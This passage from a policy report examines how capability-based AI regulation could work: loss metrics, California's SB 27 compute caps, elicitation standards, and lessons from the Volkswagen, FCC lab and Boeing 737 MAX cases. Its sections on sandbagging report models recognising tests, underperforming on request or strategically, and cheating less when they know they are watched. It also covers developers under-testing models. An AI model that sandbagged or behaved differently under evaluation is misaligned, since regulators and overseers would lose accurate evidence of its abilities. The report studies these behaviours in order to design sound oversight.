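Different tokenizers also make it harder to compare models fairly. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 225. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 225, their losses per token are 0.90 and 1.00. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this problem. Anthropic and OpenAI also use different test data, so at present only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily build a shared dataset. That body would have to keep the data secret, or developers could train on it and lower their loss without making the model better at anything else.

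Even an honestly measured loss can rank models wrongly on accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. Suppose two models answer ten questions, each with two possible answers. The first gives the correct answer a probability of 0.51 every time, so it gets all ten right with a loss of 0.67. The second gives the correct answer 0.99 on nine questions and 0.40 on the tenth, so it gets one wrong, but its loss is only 0.10. Such extreme cases are probably rare among leading models, and the problem matters mainly when two models are close to a limit.

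**A law that restricted only pre-training could push developers towards riskier methods.** Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce a model that acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and 凤凰网 reports evidence from the company that flawed environments contributed to recent incidents. Anthropic, like its rivals, depends heavily on reinforcement learning, so the warning is worth taking seriously.

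Larsen and colleagues raise a related problem they call overhang. While a limit is in force, researchers can keep finding better training methods without using them. If the limit ends, a company can apply all of them at once, and if someone steals them, a rival can do so sooner. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit, provided a reasonable third party enforces it, because gaining time now can be worth some faster progress later. They would prefer a limit that also restricted research into better algorithms.

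Kaplan's alternative is to track loss alongside a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These additional measures relate more directly to the dangers, but they can't be taken as early, which was the appeal of loss, since the first two require a model that has been through at least some reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a delay that would recover some of the lost time. If a new model advances the frontier, its developer would not use it for AI research for a set number of days after training. A regulator or evaluator could then test the model before the developer starts using it to help build the next one. The delay would not prevent theft of the model's weights, so they would need protection throughout.

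### Limits on development itself

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, goes further by restricting how fast a company may develop stronger models. Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026, with Attorney General Rob Bonta as a sponsor. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, large developers would report monthly on how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, and these reports would be independently verified.

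The bill would cap the share of computing power a company may spend on building more capable AI. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), it targets the five fastest-moving developers, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. Mowshowitz lists other provisions, including minimum spending on safety, a delay before a developer may use a new model for AI research, and possibly speed limits or absolute limits on capability.

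These provisions need different kinds of evidence. A state can check a compute share every month without testing any model. Testing works well for the delay, because the delay applies to a model that already exists. An absolute limit on capability is the hardest to enforce in advance, since a developer may not discover that it has crossed the limit until it tests the finished model. The office would have to either rely on forecasts, checkpoints or loss, with the weaknesses described above, or order the developer to stop using a model it had already built.

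People worried about AI risk reacted mostly favourably in the first days. Roon, a well-known pseudonymous commentator who works at OpenAI, supported some provisions but was concerned about the choice of fractional compute caps. One problem is that a fractional cap grows with the company. Under a 20% cap, a developer with a million chips could use 200,000 for research, and 400,000 if it bought another million to serve customers. A developer could also relabel research as customer service, which is presumably why the bill requires independent verification.

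Mowshowitz endorsed the bill while expecting "some very good objections". A year earlier, he would not have endorsed a bill like it because he would have feared that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He expects critics to argue that the bill entrenches the largest companies. He answers that its meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier developers, so it would put those companies at a disadvantage. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, so the bill's provisions may well change.

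### Which duties can wait for a test

The strength of evidence needed to justify acting early depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Let p be the chance that a model will turn out to be dangerous, h the harm that acting early would prevent if it does, and c the loss that acting early would cause. Acting early is worthwhile when p × h is greater than c, that is, when p is greater than c/h. If h is a hundred times c, any chance above 1% is enough.

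| Duty | When it must start | What should set it off |
|---|---|---|
| Notifying the regulator | Before training | Planned compute or a modest chance of crossing the line |
| Protecting the weights | Before the developer saves a capable checkpoint | The same, since waiting for proof defeats the purpose |
| Choosing tests and planning safeguards | Before training ends | The same, with updates from checkpoints |
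| Limiting internal use | When training ends | Automatic for notified models until test results arrive |
| Applying release safeguards | At release | Test results |
| Publishing results and paying for full audits | At or after release | Test results |

Notification takes so little effort that false alarms hardly matter. Security is much more expensive, but a developer that protects a harmless model has wasted only money, and it will probably need the same defences for its next model. The developer should also choose its tests and pass marks before it sees any scores, because afterwards it would be tempted to choose ones that the model passes.

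Limits on internal use can start automatically because they need only last until testing is finished, and they end if the tests find nothing dangerous. The developer loses some research time for a few weeks, which could be a serious setback in a fast race but is a much smaller loss than cancelling a model.

Stopping a training run is much harder to justify with a forecast alone, because it can waste a very large investment and forecasts are often wrong. A legislature that wants this power could require stronger evidence, such as a checkpoint that has already crossed a warning level. A general slowdown like SB 27's does not depend on a forecast about one model, and its supporters have to argue more broadly that AI is advancing faster than people can learn to control it.

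## How hard a test must try to bring out a model's abilities

A test result shows what a model did under particular conditions, which may be much less than it can do. Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's abilities. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends doing it rigorously to avoid underestimating models. A law that bases duties on a test score also has to specify how much elicitation the test must include.

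### What a score depends on

A score belongs to a model together with a test procedure. Two evaluators who give the same model the same questions can get different results because they make different choices about:

- prompting, such as whether to ask the model to reason step by step;
- the scaffold, which is the software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and continue after an error;
- the number of attempts, and whether the model learns which ones failed;
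- the token budget, which limits how much text the model can process before the evaluator stops it;
- fine-tuning, which can make a model better at using abilities it already has;
- safeguards, because a model that refuses a hacking task fails it even if it could have succeeded.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of token budgets and repeated attempts. It tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with the same scaffold. Each model tried every task ten times, with feedback on each answer in half of those runs. A run could include up to 999 answers, with a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens depending on the benchmark.

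| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain from larger budget | Average gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
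| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

The two gains overlap, so they can't be added together. The larger budget made little difference on the two software benchmarks, where evaluators already use large budgets. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 tasks.

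On most of these benchmarks, a model got full credit if any of its answers was correct. That is realistic for hacking, because an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, but it is too generous when the user can't recognise the right answer. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that received feedback could score 100% by its fourth try without knowing anything. A test can therefore also overstate ability, although the more common worry is that testers put in too little effort.

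Scores on hacking tests depend heavily on the token budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve an additional 8% or so of the institute's tasks. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. AISI also found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of points, which would be about 5.4 in this example. The model would therefore cross a 20% legal threshold at about 14 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would report 17.5%, and the law would not cover the model.

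Newer models tend to gain more from a larger token budget, so a test with a fixed budget understates their abilities more. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that one recent model could complete hacking tasks about 40 minutes long with 80% reliability on a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and tasks about 4 hours long on 50 million. The trend in task length across the best models of the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher budget. The budget would therefore also affect a trigger based on the pace of progress, like Anthropic's threshold for AI research.

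Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds on five models, using a benchmark of general assistant tasks. On the harder tasks, changing the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points, but GPT-5.5's by only 6. The 28-point gap falls to 14 if runs affected by a software fault are counted as failures rather than excluded. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool, which may explain part of the difference. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, but the results did not support this.

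### Why a legal trigger rewards low scores

Developers normally want high scores because they help sell models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, found that developers' own results on a software benchmark were 2 to 4 points higher than others' results with the same models. It attributes the gap to choices such as prompts, computing effort and the selection of the best answer. A capability trigger reverses this incentive for any model near the threshold, because a slightly lower score can save its developer the cost of audits, reports and safeguards.

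Weak testing can easily lower a score enough to matter. A drop of 10 points on GPQA-diamond would take Qwen2.5-72B from 1.11 to 0.78 on the Joint Research Centre study's index, well below the GPT-4o line of 0.99. Averaging more runs of the same weak test would not correct this error, because weak testing nearly always lowers a score, whereas sampling error can move it in either direction.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice already rewards low scores in one case. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer can skip independent outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on benchmarks. The Code limits the incentive to score low by requiring a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty and by applying its rules on rigorous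 testing to these benchmarks.

### Honest under-testing, deliberate under-testing and sandbagging by models

**Honest under-testing** happens because good elicitation takes time and money. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks adjusting scaffolds for two of the models in its study of task length, but did less for the others, as Starace notes. METR treats the resulting figures as lower bounds. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, cites METR's finding that on certain agent tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions. An honest evaluator can therefore miss an ability that the law is meant to catch.

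According to Hobbhahn and colleagues, a developer could deliberately under-test a model by making it worse at the test or by testing it half-heartedly. They would ban training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower scores, and expect statistical analysis or whistleblowers to reveal violations. Keeping the questions secret would also make it harder to train a model for a particular test. Half-hearted testing is harder to prove because a small testing budget can have an innocent explanation.

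There is more evidence that developers could deliberately under-test their models than that they have done so. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that frontier models could do worse on dangerous-capability tests while keeping their general performance, and that the people controlling a model could shape its scores. Developers have had little legal reason to do this so far, since most laws use compute triggers. Capability triggers could give them a reason similar to that of carmakers who fitted defeat devices to pass emissions tests.

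To **sandbag**, a model must suspect that it is being tested and then do less than it can. There is strong evidence that models can recognise tests. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that by June 2026, Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American ones. Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little indication of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

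There is also good evidence that models can underperform on request. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked models to score at chosen levels below their real ability. It reports that models with stronger reasoning were more prone to sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites earlier work in which some models underperformed strategically without being asked.

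It is much less clear how often this distorts ordinary capability tests, because the latest experiments mostly measure how models behave. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one test telling Claude Fable 5.2 that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's hardly changed. peralice calls this quick experiment "very tentative".

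*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) found that six models all did worse on safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it a purpose for the test shifted the results substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. So a model's awareness that it is being tested is not enough to show that its score is too low. The test's apparent purpose seems to matter more, and the purpose of a weapons-knowledge or hacking test is fairly obvious. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) cites recent results in which models showed less ability on tests that seemed to be about safety than on tests that seemed to be about capability.

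Methods for detecting deliberate underperformance remain weak. The small models in *Below-Chance Blindness* did not score below random guessing on multiple-choice questions when researchers told them to underperform. In principle, such a score would show that a model could identify some of the correct answers and was avoiding them.

The cause of a low score should affect penalties but not whether the regulation covers the model. A developer that hides an ability deserves a fine, but one that didn't know its model was hiding it probably doesn't. The model is equally capable either way, so the regulation should cover it in both cases.

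### Whether reputation is enough

Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that reputation discourages both forms of deliberate under-testing. Customers compare models on well-known benchmarks, so reporting a low score would make a developer's product look weak. This is a reasonable argument for a general index, as long as customers see the same score as the regulator.

If a law doesn't specify the scaffold for a capability test, a developer could advertise one score and file a lower one without misreporting either. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own Claude Code. Lawmakers could make such selective filing harder by requiring developers to file the highest score they have published or used in internal decisions, along with the procedure that produced it.

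A developer has no customers to impress with an unreleased model. It may still want to impress investors, but it can show them other results. Reputation gives developers even less reason to try hard on tests of dangerous capabilities, since a low score on a bioweapons test makes a company look responsible. Reputation would therefore help least with internal models and dangerous capabilities, where missing an ability could be especially harmful.

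### Four legal standards for elicitation

| Standard | Predictability | Cost | How easy it is to exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed protocol | High | Low | Hard where the rules are detailed, easier where they leave gaps |
| State-of-the-art duty | Low | High | Fairly easy, because experts can disagree about which methods qualify |
| Abilities of a realistic misuser | Moderate, if the law describes the misuser | Moderate | Easy if the developer chooses the misuser, harder if the regulator does |
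| Regulator's higher score prevails | Low near the line | Moderate to high, mostly for the regulator | Hard, if the regulator has good access and tests often enough |

#### A fixed protocol

For the four question-and-answer tests in the Joint Research Centre study, every developer would ask the model to reason before answering and would give it no worked examples. Developers would set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to 1. The protocol fixes the number of runs at one or three per test. For agent tests, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest a scaffold with a command line, Python and an editing tool. The regulator could supply the code, so a developer would know almost exactly what to do.

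The protocol does not set a minimum token budget or level of reasoning effort, so a developer could follow it fully and still cut the model off too early. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that eight of 11 models failed to produce a valid answer to a prompt within 1,500 tokens, but all 11 succeeded with 8,000. Adding a minimum budget would be an easy improvement.

Hobbhahn and colleagues base their threshold on how models compare with each other, so they do not try to bring out each model's best performance. This works if more effort would raise every model's score by about the same amount. But newer models often gain more, so testing with modest effort may understate a new model's abilities more than those of the older reference model.

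Changing the scaffold can even change how models rank. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings agreed across scaffolds. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on another benchmark, although the lower figure is very uncertain. Starace cites a larger comparison by Ndzomga, covering 33 scaffolds, in which scores shifted but rankings stayed stable. A fixed scaffold is therefore safer for ranking models on some tests than on others, and a regulator would have to check this for each agent test it adopts.

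Instead of fixing a token budget, the law could require the evaluator to keep doubling the budget until the score almost stops rising. McFadyen and colleagues describe remaining growth as weak when a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point to the score. All ten models they examined on a set of hacking tasks were still improving faster than that at 50 million tokens. The law would therefore need a maximum budget, and the regulator should treat a score that is still rising at that maximum as a lower bound on the model's ability.

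#### A state-of-the-art duty

The EU Code requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" when developers carry out a full risk assessment. Developers must minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, for example by fine-tuning it and adjusting computing effort, scaffolding and tools. The glossary in the Code's full text, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), counts it as deception when a model detects a test and then underperforms.

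This duty extends to new methods without an amendment, but a developer can't be sure in advance that it has done enough. The glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice", which is open to many interpretations. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclose with the Code's requirement. The practices it lists include flexible token limits and five attempts at a question. Such comparisons could gradually make the term clearer.

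The Code also calls on developers to give evaluators enough computing power, engineering help and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. These demands are reasonable for the models the Code covers, which are already in the EU's systemic-risk class. If a trigger included these demands, developers would have to meet them even for models that may turn out to be outside the law, so a less demanding screening test would have to come first.

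#### The abilities of a realistic misuser

The Code sets a more concrete minimum by requiring developers to draw out a model's abilities as well as the misusers in their risk scenarios could. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly aims for the effort that a motivated bad actor would make. It acknowledges that someone can always improve a model's performance a little further, so there is no clear point at which to stop.

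For hacking, the cost of a run is a useful guide to how hard a test should try. AISI paid about $10 on average for a run with a limit of 50 million tokens, and less than $60 for the most expensive one. At the average price, a criminal with $10,000 could afford 1,000 runs, so a test limited to 2.5 million tokens would underestimate even an attacker with a fairly small budget. Five runs at each of 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,550, which is above the $1,000 guideline in the Joint Research Centre study but small for a company that builds leading models.

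The law would have to specify the misuser's money, skill and access, or developers would have an incentive to assume an incompetent one. If anyone can download the model, the test should include fine-tuning, because a misuser can do that. The budget would also need regular updates, since falling prices let the same criminal buy more attempts each year. This standard fits dangerous-capability triggers best. A general index has no particular misuser, so a better fit is the Code's other minimum, which is to match the tools and scaffolding the developer expects people to use.

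#### The regulator's higher score prevails

Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator's score replace the developer's if the regulator gets a substantially better result "with the same methods" that the developer claimed to use. This rule would catch a developer that misreports its results or runs its procedure badly, but not one that openly chooses a weak procedure. Lawmakers could extend the rule to any better method that the regulator discloses and that a realistic user could apply.

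Taking the higher of two scores biases the result upward. If a model's true level is exactly at the line and both tests have ordinary sampling error, each test has a 50% chance of putting the model above the line, and the chance that at least one does is 75%. Requiring the regulator's score to be "substantially" higher than the developer's reduces this bias, because the gap would have to be larger than luck could easily explain.

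The rule also depends on the regulator's skill and access. The European Commission has invited bids for technical help that includes evaluating AI agents, so it may need outside expertise to retest models. A model that recognises tests might also underperform for the regulator. But the power to retest can deter developers from deliberately under-testing even if the regulator checks only a few models, as long as developers cannot predict which ones.

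## Performance tests in other regulated industries

Regulators of cars, radio equipment and aircraft have relied on performance tests for decades, and all have at some point received results they could not trust. Volkswagen built cars that ran cleaner in the test than on the road. A radio laboratory filed the same measurements for different products. Boeing's own staff did much of the certification work for an aircraft that the regulator did not fully understand.

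### Vehicle emissions: a product that recognised its test

A carmaker must certify to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that its vehicles meet emission limits, and it may not sell a vehicle without the agency's certificate (*EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a notice from California's air regulator, CARB). European authorities use type approval, in which they approve a whole model after tests on sample cars. Both systems traditionally tested exhaust in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers, like a treadmill, while a driver followed a fixed schedule of speeds. The schedule makes results comparable, but it also makes the test easy for a car's software to recognise.

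Volkswagen installed software in certain diesel cars that turned the emission controls fully on only during a test, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases. Such software is a "defeat device", which US law prohibits. Chu (2018), in *Emissions from most diesel cars in Europe greatly exceed laboratory testing levels*, puts the number of affected vehicles at more than 11 million.

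The evidence came from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation outside government. It wanted to find out for European governments whether diesel cars could be clean in ordinary use, and it hired West Virginia University to test some in the United States. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes how the researchers fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on set routes in California. They also drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways, and put two of the three through a laboratory test.

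One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The ICCT published the results in 2014 and informed the regulators and Volkswagen. The EPA issued its notice of violation in September 2015.

A gap between road and laboratory emissions does not prove cheating. Daniel Carder, one of the researchers, said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that he would not be surprised by a difference of three to four times over a whole trip. He also noted that the United States had no on-road emission standard for light vehicles. The ban on defeat devices made up for this because it applied to the software itself, whatever the size of the gap. But Volkswagen's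 gap was unusually easy to see, and a device that only tripled emissions could have passed for normal variation.

Chu reports that other manufacturers' diesels also polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. The ICCT later reviewed tests of European diesels built before on-road testing began, and found "suspicious" levels of nitrogen oxides in 77% to 100% of tests and vehicle averages. It considers this a sign that defeat devices were likely. The ICCT set its own threshold for "suspicious", based on how an engine should behave and on tests of other vehicles, so the figures are good grounds for an investigation but do not show what any one car's software does.

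The EU had started on a remedy before the scandal broke. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars. Most of the groups that supplied its European data belonged to a Commission working group that was already adding road tests to type approval. These tests began in 2017. Because traffic, hills and weather vary, and portable instruments are less precise than a laboratory's, the law sets the road limit by multiplying the laboratory limit by a **conformity factor**. For nitrogen oxides the factor was 2.1 at first and later 1.43, so a diesel car with a laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre could emit 168 milligrams on the road at first and about 114 later. The factor lets cars exceed the laboratory limit on the road, but only by a margin set in advance.

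### Radio equipment: checking the tester

Phones, wireless cameras and other radio equipment can interfere with other signals, so a company may not sell or import them in the United States unless they comply with the rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The tests also cover users' exposure to radio energy and whether phones work with hearing aids. The FCC leaves most of this work to private organisations. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2025) explains who does what for equipment that needs certification:

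1. An accreditation body assesses whether a laboratory is competent, and repeats the assessment at least every two years.
2. The FCC decides whether to recognise the accredited laboratory.
3. The laboratory measures the product and writes a report.
4. A certification body reviews the report and decides whether to approve the product.
5. The certification body sends the data to the FCC, and later retests a sample of the products it has approved.

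In accreditation, the first of these steps, one body checks the organization that tests the product. Accreditors assess laboratories against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, which covers competence, impartiality and the ability to produce reliable results. This system lets a small regulator oversee a large number of products, but an accreditor's visit every two years provides little evidence of whether the laboratory did the work properly on any particular day.

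In 2021 the FCC recognised SLG-CPC, an accredited laboratory in Dongguan, China. The laboratory went on to supply test reports for about 300 applications and certified the accuracy of each report. In March 2026 the FCC asked why several different products had identical test data. According to the FCC's *Order Instituting Proceeding to Withdraw Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026), SLG-CPC did not dispute the finding, identified 21 more affected products and blamed inadequate review by its staff. The FCC tentatively counts 33 incorrect or falsified reports. The laboratory should have come up for reassessment at least twice before the FCC's inquiry.

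The FCC could spot the copying because it had the underlying data for every product in one place. Retesting a few products might not have revealed the copying, since a product that nobody tested properly may still meet the standard.

Most of the FCC's recent actions concern who owns a laboratory and whether it poses a security risk, which accreditors do not consider. In May 2025 the FCC therefore barred any laboratory, certification body or accreditor in which a "prohibited entity", such as a foreign adversary's government, holds 10% or more. Laboratories, certification bodies and accreditors must also report every stake of 5% or more. By the following spring, the agency had removed more than sixteen laboratories that belonged to the Chinese government or were part of it, according to a second FCC order, *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement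 Facilities* (2026). *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake* (D'Attaray, 2026) reports that the agency removed another, SGS-CSTC Shenzhen, in November because of a state-owned stake.

In October 2026 the FCC went further and voted to stop recognising, from December 2028, any laboratory in China or in any other country that denies equal treatment to American laboratories. The FCC's chair, Brendan Carr, argued that laboratories see confidential details of products months before release and could steal designs or let insecure equipment through. He said that Chinese laboratories tested 82% of electronics in 2025 and American ones about 4%, according to The Express Tribune's *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026). China's commerce ministry replied that the ban would raise costs and delay products, as Xinhua's *China urges U.S.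 to revoke FCC restrictions on China-based testing, certification bodies* (2026) reports. Both effects are quite likely, at least at first, because so much of the testing is done in China.

A ban by location is easy to apply and needs no proof of misconduct, but it also excludes honest laboratories and would not stop a laboratory in an approved country from copying its reports. An AI regulator would need both kinds of check, because even a competent evaluator can be a poor choice. Someone who tests a model before release may have access to its weights, which are worth far more to a thief than the design of a phone.

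The FCC is also revising its checks on products after sale. Certification bodies have a benchmark of sampling 5% of the approvals they issue each year, and some have trouble getting samples from uncooperative manufacturers. A weakness of this arrangement is that a certification body that finds a bad product has usually found its own mistake. SGS North America, a testing company, suggested that the FCC choose which products to audit. The FCC agreed that it should take a more active role and ordered its engineers to publish significant failures.

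### Aircraft: certification by the manufacturer's staff

An airline cannot fly a new type of aircraft until a regulator has approved the design. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of the manufacturer's employees do part of the approval work on its behalf, because they know the aircraft well and the FAA would need far more engineers to do it all itself.

The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017. The aircraft had new flight-control software, MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS played a central part in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

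The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, examined the approval in 2019. It concluded that delegating this much work need not make aircraft less safe, provided that the FAA stays involved and supervises it properly, as AVweb's *Review Panel* reports. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. One reason was that Boeing had not fully described when the system would act or how strongly, according to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*. Another was that the FAA had assigned too few specialists. The panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing employees who held FAA authority, as Insurance Journal (2019) reports.

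In a harsher investigation, the majority staff of the House transportation committee found "inherent conflicts of interest", according to Business Jet Traveler. In one case, a Boeing employee acting for the FAA raised concerns inside the company in 2016 but did not pass them on to the agency. FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

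The two inquiries disagree less than their tone suggests. The panel accepted delegation only where the regulator understands the design well enough to decide which parts to examine itself, and both inquiries found that the FAA lacked this understanding. In December 2020 Congress barred a manufacturer's supervisors from interfering with employees who do delegated work, and required the FAA to review critical design features before delegating decisions about them.

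An AI developer's staff are in much the same position as Boeing's. They know the model best, and a regulator that sees only the tests they chose to describe may never learn that it should have asked for others.

### How far the comparison holds

| Test | What it measures | Position without a result | What the result decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle emissions | Weight of pollutant per kilometre | No sale | Whether the company may sell the car |
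| Radio certification | Radio signals and exposure to them | No sale | Whether the company may sell the device |
| Aircraft certification | Whether a design meets safety rules | No commercial flights | Whether airlines may fly the aircraft |
| Capability trigger | How well a model does open-ended tasks | No duties, unless the law presumes otherwise | Whether the law's duties apply |

Nitrogen oxides can be measured in grams both on laboratory rollers and on a hill in California, so the West Virginia researchers could use the same instrument in both places and express the gap as a ratio. No such instrument exists for a model's ability. If a model breaks into one practice network and fails on another, the evaluator has results from two different tests, and neither is the true figure against which to correct the other. A model's score also depends heavily on the tester's skill and effort, unlike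 a car's emissions.

Some older tests are less physical. Bank stress tests estimate losses in a hypothetical recession, and aircraft certification depends partly on assumptions about how people will behave. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond to a fault like the one in MCAS within four seconds. Boeing knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator session, and it withheld this from the FAA. Aviation is probably the closest of the three precedents to AI, because regulators in both fields must judge how a complex system will behave in situations that no test fully covers.

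The consequences of the result matter even more. A carmaker can't earn anything from a car until it passes, so it has to submit the car for testing. Under a simple capability trigger, a developer has no duties until a test shows that its model is over the threshold, so it gains from testing late, badly or not at all. Lawmakers could reverse this incentive by treating a model that meets some easily checked criterion as covered until a proper test shows otherwise. The EU's presumption for models trained with more than 10^25 operations already works roughly this way.

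Carmakers and AI developers also have different ways of responding to a strict test. A carmaker can pass an emissions test honestly by building a cleaner car, which is the purpose of the law. A developer whose model scores below a capability threshold may have made the model safer or only hidden what it can do, and the score would look the same either way.

However, a capability trigger is easier to defend than a product test in one respect. A car that wrongly fails its test stays off the market, whereas the developer of a model that the law wrongly covers usually only has to file some reports, undergo audits and add safeguards.

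### Which lessons carry over

Testing in conditions of real use matters even more for AI than for cars, because some models recognise tests without being told to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do this. Evaluators could use tasks taken from real work, with the tools that customers have and few signs that the tasks are tests. They could also test a released model through an ordinary customer account, without telling the developer, to check that the public version is no more capable than the one submitted. Testing through a customer account works for general ability but poorly for weapons or hacking, where the evaluator needs a version without safeguards and the developer will therefore know who is testing it.

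AI regulation could borrow two more ideas from the emissions rules. A regulator could announce in advance how far an independent score may exceed the developer's before it opens an investigation, much as a conformity factor does for cars. It would have to set that margin from repeated tests of the same models, since nobody has a figure for AI like Carder's three to four times. A law could also prohibit making a model underperform on official tests, whatever the effect on its score, so that the regulator would not have to prove that the model was actually over the threshold.

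Checks after sale also apply to AI models. Inspectors retest cars and radios partly because the units sold may differ from the sample tested. Copies of a model's weights are identical, so a regulator does not need to sample them, but it does need to retest the model as evaluators find better ways to bring out its abilities. A model that fell below the threshold in March may cross it in September with no change to its weights. The SLG-CPC case is a good reason to require developers to file complete records of their test runs as well as the scores, so that a regulator could check for copied results or runs stopped early.

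A university team was also able to expose Volkswagen by testing only three cars, because anyone could obtain a diesel car and drive it. Outsiders can similarly test a public AI model, but not one that a company uses only internally.

The argument for keeping a tester's income independent of the result is strong in principle, but the three precedents support it unevenly. The aviation evidence is the most direct, since the panel found that people whose salaries Boeing paid were under pressure. The FCC's order on SLG-CPC does not establish whether the laboratory reused its data out of carelessness, to please customers at low cost, or for some other reason. Still, a manufacturer that chooses its own laboratory can take its business elsewhere after an unwelcome result. In 2025 the FCC also asked whether a certification body should be allowed to review tests by a laboratory with the same owner.

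A developer near a capability threshold would have the same reason to avoid a thorough evaluator. Developers could instead pay a fixed fee into a common fund, and the regulator would use it to choose and pay the evaluator. The evaluator would earn the same amount whatever it found, and the developer could not replace it.

Paying evaluators independently would not have been enough at the FAA. The agency's specialists did not work for Boeing, but too few of them were assigned to the 737 MAX, and their managers sometimes sided with the company against them. An AI regulator would also have to employ staff who can understand the evaluators' findings, and require managers to explain in writing when they overrule those staff.

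## Who runs the tests and who approves the testers

A law with a capability trigger has to specify whose test results count. They could come from the developer, an assessor the developer hires, a body licensed by the state, or a government institute.

| Who tests | Access | Independence | Skill | Capacity | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
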